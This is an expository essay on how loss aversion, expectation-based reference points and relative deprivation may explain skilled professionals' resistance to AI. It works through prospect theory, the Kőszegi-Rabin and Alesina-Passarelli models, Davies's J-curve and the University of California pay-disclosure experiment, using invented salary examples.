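# Loss Aversion and Expectation Gaps in Skilled Professionals' Resistance to Technological Change

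## What reference points, loss aversion and resistance mean

Skilled workers often object to technology that threatens their pay or standing, and economists, psychologists and political scientists give different reasons why. One of the best-known is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, a software developer in the United States who earns $180,000 a year might read a forecast that AI tools will reduce pay in the field by 10 percent, which would lower the developer's salary to $162,000. That is still a high income, but it buys less, which is reason enough to dislike the forecast. Loss aversion is the further claim that the $18,000 difference will matter more to the developer because it is a loss. Whether the developer sees it as a loss depends on the salary they compare $162,000 with.

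### Four possible reference points

In economics, a reference point is the level of income or status from which a person counts gains and losses. Present pay is the obvious candidate, and Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, built their account of everyday choices around a status quo or reference level of this kind. They also allowed that "aspirations, expectations, norms, and social comparisons" can shift the reference point, in a line quoted by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) in *Searching for the Reference Point*.

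This gives the developer at least three possible reference points other than present pay. One is the pay the developer expected to reach by now or soon. Another is what colleagues earn. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed the pay of all university staff, then surveyed both those they had told and those they had not. Among those told, employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median became no happier. The third is a parent's occupation. In *Disappointed Expectations*, Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022) argue that it is a child's first example of what work is and what it brings, and that people measure their own achievements against it for life.

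The choice of reference point matters a great deal. The table below uses invented figures, with income standing in for status, which is broader. The developer expected to earn $210,000, colleagues typically earn $170,000 today, and the better-paid of the developer's parents earned $90,000 in today's money.

| Reference point | Level | Forecast pay of $162,000 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Present pay | $180,000 | a loss of $18,000 |
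| Expected pay | $210,000 | a loss of $48,000 |
| Peers' pay, after the same 10 percent cut | $153,000 | a gain of $9,000 |
| Parent's income | $90,000 | a gain of $72,000 |

In the third row, the forecast is for lower pay across the whole field. A developer who compares their pay only with other developers' pay therefore keeps almost the same lead as before, but one who compares it with the pay of friends in medicine or law, which has held up, sees a loss.

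The table also shows a weakness of the theory. If researchers can pick the reference point after seeing how people behave, they can explain almost any reaction, and Baillon and colleagues complain that this freedom makes rigorous tests impossible. They therefore had people choose between gambles with payoffs of up to a week's salary, and estimated which of six reference-point rules best fitted each person's choices. The status quo and a security level, meaning the largest amount a person could be sure of getting, together accounted for more than 60 percent of the subjects. Rules based on expectations accounted for 20 percent at most. This is some support for starting with present pay. But an "expectation" in that experiment was based only on the odds and payoffs of the gamble on offer, which is very different from expecting a salary and planning a mortgage around it.

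### The value function

The standard picture of loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. Their value function plots the felt value of a change on the vertical axis against the change from a reference point on the horizontal axis, with gains to the right and losses to the left. The curve is a lopsided S that passes through zero at the reference point and bends sharply there. It falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains, and it flattens on both sides as the change gets larger.

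O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, point out that the bend appeared only in Kahneman and Tversky's drawing and that most later researchers assumed it. They also note that loss aversion was the part of the theory its inventors were least confident about.

The simplest formula leaves out the flattening and keeps the difference in slope:

v(x) = x, if x is zero or more

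v(x) = λx, if x is less than zero

Here x is the outcome minus the reference point, and λ (lambda) is the loss-aversion coefficient, or how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. Estimates of λ differ, and the 2 used here is only an example. Measured from present pay, the forecast cut of $18,000 has a value of −36,000, while a raise of the same size would have a value of +18,000. Measured from expected pay, the forecast has a value of −96,000. Measured from the parent's income, its value is +72,000, because the outcome is then a gain and λ applies only to losses. Raising λ makes a loss weigh more, but it can't turn a gain into a loss the way moving the reference point can.

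In choices that involve no risk, economists usually add this gain-loss term to the ordinary usefulness of the money. The developer whose pay falls to $162,000 therefore suffers both from having less to spend and from the sense of having gone down. When λ is 1, a pay cut still hurts, but no more than an equal raise would please.

### Loss aversion, risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility

Loss aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility. Risk aversion is a preference for a certain amount over a gamble with the same average. A developer who would rather have $180,000 for sure than a coin flip between $160,000 and $200,000 is risk-averse. Diminishing marginal utility means that an extra dollar matters less the more money someone has. If the usefulness of income grows with its logarithm, a common assumption, an extra $10,000 is worth about four times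 as much to a person on $40,000 as to the developer on $180,000. Loss aversion requires neither a gamble nor a difference in wealth, only that a loss matters more than a gain of the same size, so that at λ = 2, losing $1,000 hurts as much as gaining $2,000 pleases.

The confusion goes back to the older theory of expected utility, in which people are risk-averse exactly when each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. A single curve therefore described both how people value money and how they respond to risk. That curve also produces a mild effect that resembles loss aversion but involves no reference point. Under the logarithmic assumption, a cut of $18,000 from $180,000 weighs about 11 percent more than a raise of $18,000. For a cut of half the developer's pay, against a raise of the same size, the difference is about 71 percent. Researchers who find that large income losses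 hurt more than large gains please have to subtract this effect before attributing the rest to loss aversion.

Small bets distinguish loss aversion from diminishing marginal utility more clearly. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin about a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, which many people would turn down. Rabin showed that if diminishing marginal utility were the reason, and a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, that person would also have to refuse a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large, and nobody is that cautious. Loss aversion can explain the first refusal without implying the second. At λ = 2, a $100 loss weighs as much as a $200 gain, so the person declines the chance to win $110 but would accept a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win any amount above $2,000.

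In an older story, the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague at lunch a coin flip to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets in a row. In the simple formula, refusing the single bet implies a λ above 2. Accepting a hundred bets also makes sense, because the chance of losing money overall is only about 0.04 percent. The choice can therefore depend on how many outcomes a person considers together. The same change may look like a loss to a developer who considers only next year's pay and like a comfortable gain to one who adds up pay over a whole career.

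When every option is a loss, the simple formula multiplies them all by λ, so λ does not affect how they rank. Suppose the developer must choose between a certain pay cut of $20,000 and a coin flip between no cut and a cut of $40,000. At λ = 2, both options have a value of −40,000. On Kahneman and Tversky's full curve, which flattens as losses grow, the coin flip has the higher value. People who expect only pay cuts may therefore take chances that they would refuse in better times.

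### Expectation gaps

An expectation gap is the difference between the income or status a person expected and what they got. It can open even while income is rising. Suppose a developer earning $180,000 expected to make $210,000 but gets $190,000. The developer has a $10,000 raise and a $20,000 expectation gap, but earnings data alone would show only the raise.

The gap is calculated by subtraction and doesn't measure how heavily the shortfall weighs, so a person with a λ of 1 can have one. Expectations are hard to establish because few people wrote them down. Kurer and van Staalduinen worked around this by using German household panel data to predict each person's occupational status in adulthood. They based the prediction on facts about the father, such as education and job, and about the respondent's own youth, such as school grades and region. They then compared it with the status the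 person had reached and called the difference status discordance. The prediction reflects what someone from a given background could reasonably have expected, which may differ from what that person actually expected.

### What counts as resistance

Resistance here means any action against a technology's adoption. The most private form is non-use. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) lists reduced use and dysfunctional use alongside it, and describes a form it calls rivalry, in which workers engage actively with the technology because they see it as a threat to their occupation. Token use is harder to spot because the worker runs the tool often enough to satisfy a manager but otherwise carries on as before. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, even when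 it slows them down. Smith (2026), in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?*, describes outright sabotage and faked skills.

Workers can also keep what they know to themselves. Organisational researchers call this knowledge hiding, and *From Synergy to Strain* lists its usual forms as pretending not to know, changing the subject and making excuses. The practice long predates AI, but AI gives workers a new reason to do it. Michelle (2026) reports in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* that workers are holding back expertise from colleagues for fear that their companies will use it to train AI.

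The remaining forms of resistance are public and usually collective. A union can bargain over when an employer may introduce a tool and who shares the savings. A professional body can support regulation, such as a rule that a licensed person must sign off on the work.

Researchers have to measure these actions separately from attitudes, because either can occur without the other. One developer may detest a coding assistant but use it all day because the employer insists, while another may like it and hide the fact. An employer who judged attitudes by visible use could misjudge both. In *The question behind AI panic*, Trattner (2026) suggests that workers may conceal the time AI saves them because working faster makes them look replaceable. This concealment is the opposite of the exaggeration that Hale describes. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites surveys in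 which 53 percent of employees did not tell their employers that they used generative AI.

Attitudes to a technology can combine several concerns. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025), which introduces a questionnaire on the subject, counts three attitudes as negative: refusal to accept that the technology works, moral objections to it, and fear of its effects on society, including the labour market. Only the last has much to do with income. The same feeling can also lead to different actions. Some of the disappointed Germans in Kurer and van Staalduinen's data stopped voting, while others voted for radical parties.

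### Skilled professionals and four explanations

Most workers would dislike a pay cut, but skilled professionals have also trained for longer. Their years of study are hard to recover, are often of little use in another field, and create firm expectations about what the career should bring. Their pay also depends on a skill that few others have, so a tool that lets a beginner do most of a developer's job can lower the pay for that job even if the developer is as good at it as before. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* describes unique professional knowledge as a core career resource that employees may feel they are losing as AI comes to match it. Many professionals also build an identity on their skill, so a fall in its price can feel like a judgement on them.

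None of this makes hostility certain. Merchant (2026), in *Why office workers are turning against AI*, describes an analysis of workplace reviews on the website Glassdoor in which software engineers wrote about AI more favourably than not. Where professionals do resist, there are four main explanations:

1. They feel a forecast pay cut as a loss from their reference point, and it weighs more with them than an equal raise would.
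2. They have fallen short, or fear falling short, of the status that their upbringing and training led them to expect.
3. They are defending their income, as any sensible person would, and need no special sensitivity to losses to do so.
4. They care about the craft itself, their standing in it and their control over how they work, which is close to Merchant's view that liking or disliking AI at work comes down to power.

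## The first explanation: a forecast pay cut is felt as a loss

Loss aversion explains resistance best if people compare their pay with what they recently expected to earn, and if news that lowers those expectations hurts as soon as it arrives. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin built each idea into a formal model. If both are true, a developer whose salary has never fallen can still experience a forecast pay cut as a loss.

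### Expectations as the reference point

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, separate what an outcome is worth in itself from how it compares with the reference point:

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r)

n(c|r) = μ(m(c) − m(r))

μ(x) = ηx, if x is zero or more

μ(x) = ηλx, if x is less than zero

Here c is what the person gets, r is the reference point, and u(c|r) is the person's overall satisfaction with c, judged from r. Consumption utility, m(c), is the ordinary usefulness of the outcome, regardless of what the person expected. Gain-loss utility, n(c|r), is the pleasure or pain of ending up above or below the reference point. The function μ (mu) turns the difference in usefulness between c and r into that feeling. It multiplies gains by η (eta), the weight of such feelings relative to ordinary usefulness, and losses by both η and λ, the loss-aversion coefficient.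 If a person cares about several things, such as pay and free time, the formula applies to each separately and the results add up. Kőszegi and Rabin allow μ to flatten as gains and losses grow, but they use this straight-line version in their examples.

Their main innovation is to define r as the beliefs about the outcome that a person held in the recent past, between first thinking about the matter and shortly before the outcome arrived. Those beliefs can cover several possibilities, and the person compares the outcome with each one, weighted by its probability. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50 feels a gain compared with the $0 and a stronger loss compared with the $100.

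Kőszegi and Rabin argue that people judge a salary against what they expected to earn, rather than what they earn now. Most of the experiments that seem to favour the status quo fit either account, they say, because people expected to keep what they had. The two accounts make different predictions when someone expects a change. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 will feel a loss, even if it is more money than they have ever had. Shopkeepers don't feel a loss when they sell their stock, because they expected to sell it. The ordinary dislike of wage cuts is also hard to explain without expectations, because an employee whose salary falls is still adding to their wealth every month, only more slowly than they had expected. The gambling experiment by Baillon and colleagues is evidence against the expectations account, though its stakes were far smaller than a year's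 pay.

### The developer's choice

Suppose the developer on $180,000 can vote on a plan to reorganise the company around AI tools, with an even chance of then earning $205,000 or $160,000. The average is $182,500, slightly more than present pay. To keep the sums simple, let m(c) be the salary in thousands of dollars, which leaves out diminishing marginal utility. Let η be 1, so income and feelings of gain or loss have equal weight, and let λ be 2. The table shows how both options score against getting exactly the salary the developer expected.

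| Salary the developer expected | Part of the score | Keep $180,000 | Accept the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | Income | 0 | +2.5 |
| | Gain or loss | 0 | −7.5 |
| | Total | 0 | −5 |
| $160,000 | Income | +20 | +22.5 |
| | Gain or loss | +20 | +22.5 |
| | Total | 40 | 45 |

A developer who expected $180,000 sees a possible gain of $25,000 and a possible loss of $20,000. Because the loss counts double, the feelings average out, in thousands, at (25 − 40) ÷ 2 = −7.5. This outweighs the $2,500 increase in average income, so the developer votes against the plan. A colleague with the same salary, prospects and λ who expected only $160,000 has nothing to lose under either option and votes for the plan.

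The developer is less cautious than a λ of 2 might suggest. Each dollar below the reference point lowers the total score by 3, 1 for the money and 2 for the loss, while each dollar above it raises the score by 2, so losses weigh only one and a half times as much as gains. The developer would accept the plan if the better outcome were above $210,000. Researchers who infer loss aversion from choices will therefore estimate a smaller number than the λ in this formula, as Kőszegi and Rabin point out.

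A developer who expects the plan to go ahead, with an even chance of $205,000 or $160,000, would feel cancellation partly as the loss of the $205,000. On the scale of u, in thousands, going ahead now scores 171.25 and keeping $180,000 scores 165, so the developer wants the plan to go ahead. Kőszegi and Rabin use the term personal equilibrium for a plan that a person would carry out once they expected to. Here accepting and refusing both qualify. They assume that people who can choose their plans in advance pick the one with the highest expected score, which here is refusal, at 180. But if management has made the change seem inevitable, the developer can no longer choose what to expect, and loss aversion makes the plan more attractive.

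In the same paper they prove that when every option is certain and known in advance, a person following such a plan chooses the option with the highest consumption utility, so loss aversion has no effect on the choice. Loss aversion therefore adds to resistance only where there is surprise or uncertainty, and forecasts about AI and pay involve plenty of both. A modest pay cut that everyone had known about for a decade should provoke no more opposition than the lost money alone would justify.

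### Pain before any pay falls

In the 2006 model, the developer feels nothing until the outcome arrives. Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, let changes in belief hurt or please by themselves:

uₜ = m(cₜ) + Σ γ(t,τ) × N(F(t,τ) | F(t−1,τ)), summed over every period τ from t to T

The present period is t, the last period is T, and τ (tau) is each period from t to T. On the left, uₜ is satisfaction in the present period, and m(cₜ) is the ordinary usefulness of what the person consumes in it. F(t,τ) is what the person now believes about consumption in period τ, and F(t−1,τ) is what they believed one period earlier. N is the gain or loss from replacing the old belief with the new one. To calculate it, Kőszegi and Rabin compare the worst 1 percent of possibilities under the new belief with the worst 1 percent under the old, then the next worst, and so on up to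 the best, and apply μ to each difference. The weight of news about period τ is γ (gamma), which is 1 for the present period and between 0 and 1 for later ones, and never falls as a period gets closer.

The terms for future periods represent news utility, the pleasure or pain people feel now when their beliefs about the future change. Suppose the developer was sure of earning $200,000 in five years but, after reading a convincing forecast, is now sure of earning $160,000. Income again stands in for consumption, measured in thousands of dollars, with η = 1 and λ = 2. If news about that year counts in full (γ = 1), the forecast produces news utility of 2 × (−40) = −80 on the day the developer reads it. A revision from $160,000 to $200,000 would produce +40. If distant news counts half as much, the figures are −40 and +20.

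When the year arrives and the developer earns $160,000, they have less to spend but feel no further loss, because they already expect that salary. On this account, they felt all the disappointment earlier, before their pay fell, so payroll records from that time would show no cut.

A forecast that falls from $200,000 to $160,000 and then recovers also leaves the developer worse off. At full weight, the two changes score −80 + 40 = −40, although expected pay is back where it started. A run of contradictory predictions about AI and wages could therefore wear people down even if the predictions cancelled out on average. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that people in their model do better to receive information all at once than in pieces, provided that this delays none of it. This gives people a reason to avoid piecemeal news, but not to avoid learning everything at once. Kőszegi and Rabin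 also cite experiments in which people bet less on a lottery when they learned the result of every round than when they learned only the combined result of three. When Haigh and List repeated the experiment with professional traders, the difference was larger than among undergraduates, so professional experience doesn't obviously protect against this effect.

Taken literally, though, the model implies that an endless stream of tiny updates would make a person infinitely miserable. Kőszegi and Rabin call this unrealistic because people don't completely reset their expectations after every piece of news, and nobody pays attention to all of it. They also admit that researchers know very little about γ. A forecast for ten years from now may barely hurt. If so, news utility explains much less of the reaction to AI than we would infer from the figure of −80.

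### Who should resist, and for how long

If this explanation is right, incumbents should resist more than entrants. A graduate who chose software after reading the gloomy forecasts may expect to earn $160,000 and feel no loss on getting it, while a developer used to $180,000 would feel a $20,000 loss. The same reasoning applies beyond pay. Suppose a say over which AI tools the team uses is worth $10,000 a year to a developer. We can calculate the most a developer would pay for it with the formula Kőszegi and Rabin apply to a shopper buying shoes, using the same values of η and λ. Newcomers who never expected a say would pay about $6,700. An incumbent who expected to have one for free would pay up to $10,000 to keep it. An incumbent who had already budgeted for the cost, perhaps as union dues, would pay up to $15,000, because spending the money would no longer feel like a loss. People who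 have planned for the cost of resisting should therefore resist more than those who did not expect it.

A gap between incumbents and entrants is weak evidence for loss aversion, because incumbents often also have more money at stake. A better test would compare people with the same prospects who had expected different things.

Resistance should also fade as workers come to expect the lower pay. When pay falls unexpectedly from $180,000 to $160,000, the developer loses 60 points, 20 for the lower income and 40 for the sense of loss. Once the developer expects $160,000, the 40 disappear and the 20 remain. In the 2009 model this takes exactly one period, but a period has no fixed length, so how fast people adapt has to be measured. If workers opposed a technology just as strongly after they had clearly come to expect the lower pay, their opposition could not come from this sense of loss.

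Kőszegi and Rabin note in both papers that people underestimate how much a change in circumstances will alter their preferences. The developer may therefore fight a pay cut as if the 40 points would last for ever, and give up more to prevent it than they would if they knew how they would feel in a few years.

A certain loss can make a risky fight attractive to people who have not yet adapted to it. Kahneman and Tversky observed in 1979 that people who have not come to terms with a loss will often take risks they would otherwise refuse. As in the earlier choice between a certain pay cut and a coin flip, this happens because the value function flattens as losses grow, not because λ is high.

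Suppose the developer faces a certain cut to $160,000 but could join a strike. The strike has an even chance of saving the $180,000 salary, but if it fails, pay drops to $140,000. On the straight-line formula, the certain cut scores −60 and a failed strike scores −120. The strike therefore averages −60, and the developer is indifferent. If the curve flattens a little, a $40,000 loss might feel about 1.87 times as bad as a $20,000 loss instead of twice as bad. A failed strike then scores −112 and the strike averages −56, so the developer would join, even if the chance of failure were 53 percent.

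This preference is fragile because the second $20,000 comes out of a smaller income and so matters more in ordinary terms. Kőszegi and Rabin expect this to counteract the flattening when losses are large. In the example, if the usefulness of income grows with its logarithm, the strike's advantage shrinks from 4 points to less than 1. Loss aversion can explain why someone would gamble on a strike or a lawsuit over a modest cut, but it explains less well why anyone would stake a whole career.

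### From workers to voters

Workers who want legal limits on a technology need support from voters, most of whom belong to other professions. Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, work out what happens when all those voters are loss-averse and the present policy is their reference point. Each voter has a view of the benefits B(p) and the costs C(p) of setting a policy at level p. If s is the present level, the voter's satisfaction is:

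B(p) − C(p) − k[C(p) − C(s)], if p is s or higher

B(p) − C(p) − k[B(s) − B(p)], if p is lower than s

The extra weight of a loss, k, is added to its ordinary weight of 1, so a loss counts double when k = 1. Alesina and Passarelli write this extra weight as λ. A stricter policy causes a loss by raising costs, and a looser one causes a loss by lowering benefits.

If a rule requires a licensed engineer to approve certain kinds of software, then at k = 1 a voter supports a small extension of it only if the added safety is worth more than twice the added cost. The voter supports a small relaxation only if the saving is worth more than twice the safety given up. Voters who meet neither condition prefer the current rule. If they include the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, the rule stays. Loss aversion is enough to produce this status quo bias, without a veto or special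 majority. Small changes in opinion then have no effect on policy. When a large change in opinion does alter policy, it does so by less than it would without loss aversion.

Once a new policy becomes the reference point, the same mechanism protects it. Alesina and Passarelli's example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law. In many 2010 polls, opponents outnumbered supporters, but by October 2018 supporters led by 50.0 to 40.4 percent. People may have grown attached to what they had, but they may also have seen that the law worked better than they had feared.

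Voters' loss aversion can help or hurt skilled workers. Loss-averse voters will tend to defend existing licensing rules, which helps a profession keep AI out of the tasks reserved for its members. But companies can usually adopt AI without asking voters, and a new law to restrict it would itself change present policy. By the time a profession has organised a campaign, voters may be used to cheap AI services and see the restriction as a loss.

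The model also predicts that older voters will resist changing the present policy more than younger ones, and that ageing societies will reform less. The psychological cost of a change falls entirely in the period when it happens, while the benefits last for the rest of the voter's life. A voter with n periods left therefore behaves as if the extra weight of a loss were k/n. If a period is the ten years people take to get used to a policy, and k = 1, a voter with ten years to live counts losses double, while one with fifty years to live gives them a weight of 1.2.

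In an example from the earlier version of *Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli 2015), a small share of older voters can block a cut in public spending. Spending starts 50 percent above the efficient level, old voters have one period left, and young voters have two. At the assumed level of loss aversion, about 77 percent of the old and 47 percent of the young oppose a cut. A majority of the young want change, but spending stays where it is as long as the old make up at least a ninth of the electorate.

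That comparison holds everything equal between the generations except the time horizon. In a threatened profession, a developer of 30 has far more years of pay at stake than one of 60. Self-interest could therefore lead the younger developer to oppose the change more strongly, so age alone will not distinguish the two explanations.

In the 2015 version, voters also underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change, expecting it to take two periods when it takes only one. Alesina and Passarelli measure this error with α, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 1 for none, and show that voters act as if the extra weight on losses were k(1 + α)/n. With no foresight, that weight is twice what it would be with perfect foresight. Voters therefore begin with a small reform, get used to it sooner than they expected, and then vote to go further. Alesina and Passarelli leave this step out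 of the published model, and they acknowledge in the 2019 paper that researchers know little about how long people take to get used to a policy.

People can also favor the status quo without being loss averse. Alesina and Passarelli contrast their account with one by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, in which voters don't know whether they will gain from a reform. A reform that would benefit most people can then fail because too many of them think they will probably lose. Few professionals can be sure whether they will gain or lose from an AI transition, so their caution might reflect their odds of losing rather than loss aversion.

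### A reference point that fits any behaviour

Researchers also have the freedom that Baillon and colleagues complained of when they explain the developer's vote. They can say afterwards that a developer who voted against the reorganisation had expected $180,000, and that one who voted for it had expected $160,000.

Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, prove that this problem is general. A model of this kind can fit any record of what a consumer buys unless the available data allow a researcher to predict reference points precisely. Even then, it can fit virtually any record unless sensitivity is constant, which roughly means that each additional loss hurts as much as the last. The prediction about risky fights conflicts with this second condition because it depends on each additional loss hurting less. To test that prediction, a researcher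 would have to specify both the reference point and the shape of the curve in advance.

Kőszegi and Rabin derive the reference point from the situation. They assume rational expectations, meaning that people correctly foresee both the range of outcomes they face and how they themselves will respond. A researcher who knows the distribution of salaries and the options can then calculate what a developer should have expected, and cannot adjust it afterwards. Kőszegi and Rabin's stated aim is a theory with no free parameters in the choice of reference point.

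Applying Kőszegi and Rabin's theory requires deciding what counts as a recent expectation. A developer may have expected one salary on leaving university and a much lower one last month, so an offer between the two could be a loss or a gain depending on which expectation is used. In their 2009 paper, Kőszegi and Rabin write that perhaps the theory's greatest weakness is that it takes as given which decisions and risks a person has in mind. The theory also assumes rational expectations, which is a strong assumption about a technology on which even specialists disagree. Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty by asking people what they expect to earn before giving them a forecast, provided that people answer accurately.

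Taxi drivers have provided one of the longest-running tests. In 1997, Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they stopped once they reached a daily target. Kőszegi and Rabin's model allows this only when the high earnings are a surprise, because a driver who expects a good day sets a higher target. Blow and Crawford reanalysed a later set of drivers one by one and found that neither the standard nor the reference-dependent model was clearly better overall. The reference-dependent model predicted better for a significant fraction of drivers, and targets for hours mattered more than targets for earnings, which surprised the researchers.

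## The second explanation: status falls short of what was expected

Kőszegi and Rabin's model does not specify which expectation counts when a person has held several. In the second explanation of resistance, it is an old one, the career that someone's upbringing, education or profession led them to expect. People who fall short of it may feel deprived of something they were owed, even if their income has never fallen.

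Suppose a computing graduate expected to earn $120,000 but earns $85,000, and each of the graduate's parents earns $60,000. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| The graduate compares $85,000 with | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each parent's pay | $60,000 | a gain of $25,000 |
| Own pay last year | $80,000 | a gain of $5,000 |
| Typical pay in the same office | $82,000 | a gain of $3,000 |
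| Pay of friends from the same course | $115,000 | a loss of $30,000 |
| The career the graduate expected | $120,000 | a loss of $35,000 |

A study of social mobility would show a child earning 42 percent more than either parent. But the graduate chose the degree, and perhaps borrowed to pay for it, on the strength of the $120,000. (Whether real computing graduates face such a gap is a separate question.)

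The best argument for this explanation is that people can become resentful when their income has not changed. Employees who learn that their colleagues earn more become less satisfied, although their own pay is the same. Germans who have done worse than their background predicted are more likely to reject the main political parties than people with similar incomes and education who have done at least as well as predicted. The explanation also accounts for anger better than loss alone does, because people who think they were promised money have a reason to blame someone when they do not get it, while people who simply lose money may only be sad.

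### Runciman and relative deprivation

Social scientists call this feeling relative deprivation. Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, credits the idea to Stouffer, an American sociologist who surveyed soldiers during the Second World War. In Stouffer's best-known example, men in the military police, where promotion was slow, were happier with their chances of promotion than men in the air corps, where promotion was fast and a man who had not been promoted could see many others who had.

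The British sociologist W. G. Runciman developed the idea in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). He defined people as relatively deprived of something if they lack it, want it, see others who have it, and think it feasible that they should have it too. The "others" can include their own past or expected future selves, so the graduate could be relatively deprived of $120,000 without knowing anyone who earns it. The feasibility condition explains why the graduate does not resent lacking a film star's income.

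The theory applies to the well-off as much as to the poor. Webber, in *Relative deprivation*, places Runciman between the earlier sociologists Émile Durkheim, who stressed how the better-off suffer when they no longer know what to expect, and Robert Merton, who stressed the poor. Runciman found that people in Britain mostly compared themselves with others in similar circumstances, which helps explain why great inequality can cause little resentment. The finding also suggests that a developer on $180,000 will take little comfort from earning several times as much as a cleaner.

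Runciman distinguished personal deprivation, in which someone feels worse off than other individuals, from group deprivation, in which they feel that their whole group is worse off than another. The difference matters for resistance because a developer who has fallen behind other developers has a reason to change jobs or learn new skills, while one who thinks all developers are losing ground to managers or shareholders has a reason to join a union.

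Runciman combined the two kinds of deprivation into four types of people, including the "doubly deprived", who are dissatisfied with both their group's position and their own place in it. Osborne et al. (2013), in *Doubling down on deprivation*, looked for these types in two studies by sorting people by their patterns of answers, and did not find them. People in every cluster reported moderate personal deprivation, and the clusters differed mainly in how deprived people thought their group was.

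The standard and more basic objection is that the theory does not say whom people will compare themselves with, or on what. Walker and Pettigrew (1984), in *Relative deprivation theory*, listed both among the field's unresolved issues. A researcher could therefore explain the graduate's anger by a comparison with friends from the course, or contentment by a comparison with the parents. Baillon and colleagues complained of the same freedom in loss aversion. Walker and Pettigrew also listed the distinction between the cognitive and affective sides of deprivation, roughly between noticing that one has less and resenting it, which matters here because only resentment gives people a motive to resist.

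### Davies and the J-curve

In 1962 the American political scientist James C. Davies used disappointed expectations to explain revolutions. Davies read Karl Marx as expecting revolution when conditions got worse, while Alexis de Tocqueville thought it came when an oppressive government relaxed and raised hopes it could not meet. Davies combined the two views by proposing that revolution comes when a long period of improvement is followed by a sudden decline. During the improvement, people expect more each year, but the gap between what they want and what they get stays tolerable. When conditions decline, expectations keep rising for a while, and the gap becomes intolerable. The theory is called the J-curve because, on a graph, actual conditions rise and then turn sharply down, like a J tipped over.

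The theory seems to fit a profession whose members have enjoyed decades of rising pay and then hear that AI will end it. It also implies that they might be angrier than people in a profession that has always been badly paid. However, the theory has done poorly in tests.

Miller, Bolce and Halligan (1977), in *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots*, examined Davies's claim that his J-curve theory explained the riots in American cities in the 1960s. Davies had divided average family income by average years of schooling, for non-white Americans and for the whole population, and treated the ratio of the two results as a measure of non-white satisfaction. The ratio rose from 57.5 percent in 1940 to a peak of 85.8 percent in the early 1950s and then fell. The decline began about a decade too early for the theory, so Davies had to add that violence in the South later turned the frustration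 into riots.

Miller and colleagues recalculated the measure from surveys of individuals between 1956 and 1968. In four of the seven survey years, Black respondents got slightly more income per year of schooling than white respondents did. This did not mean that they were better off, because people with little schooling tend to have a high ratio of income to schooling, a problem that Davies's averages had hidden. For example, someone who earns $3,000 after six years of school gets $500 per year of schooling, while someone who earns $6,400 after sixteen years gets only $400.

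The surveys also asked people how their finances were changing. If Davies was right, the share of Black northerners who saw an improvement should have risen until about 1964 and then fallen sharply. Instead it went from 33 percent in 1956 to 21, 46, 21 and 44 percent in the next four surveys, then to 33 percent in 1966. The fall after 1964 was smaller than either of the two earlier ones. People's expectations also didn't reliably follow their experience. Among Black northerners, the correlation between past and expected changes in their finances ranged from −0.24 in 1958 to 0.71 in 1960.

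Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers can't infer frustration from economic statistics, because deprivation exists only if people perceive it. They also describe David Snyder and Charles Tilly's finding that political violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not fit the J-curve. Davies replied that a long national series covering many kinds of disorder was not a fair test of the theory. But he had already applied the theory to student protests, draft riots and the Pullman railway strike, so it was hard to limit it to revolutions.

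Miller and colleagues suggested that wild swings in people's fortunes and hopes, rather than a rise followed by a fall, might have made the riots more likely. They admitted they could not connect the swings to the violence either. If they were right, contradictory forecasts about AI could provoke more opposition than a steady decline in pay.

### Colleagues' pay at the University of California

Card and colleagues' experiment on University of California staff avoids much of this difficulty, because they surveyed the people whose comparisons they had changed. A few days before the survey, they emailed some staff at three campuses about the website that listed everyone's pay. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 percent to almost half. At the Los Angeles campus, 87 percent of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

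Among employees paid less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered satisfaction with pay and work by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It raised the share who were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The share who were both dissatisfied and very likely to look rose by 5.2 points, or 40 percent. These averages include the many people who got the email but never visited the site, so the effect on those who visited it was probably larger. Employees above the median showed no significant change.

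Most of the effect came from the lowest-paid quarter of each department. An employee's rank also mattered more than how many dollars below the median they earned.

The email's mention of research on "pay inequality" could itself have upset people, so the economists sent some Los Angeles staff a similar email about a site that listed only top administrators' pay. This email had no significant effect on low earners. The economists also considered whether low-paid staff might take their colleagues' salaries as a sign of what they could earn later. If so, low-paid staff should have become happier, but they did not. However, a person can expect a raise and still resent having waited for it.

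Only about a fifth of staff answered the survey, and what people say about looking for work may not predict what they do. When Card and colleagues checked the staff directories two to three years later, the email appeared to raise departures among the lowest-paid quarter by 2.3 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to confirm an effect.

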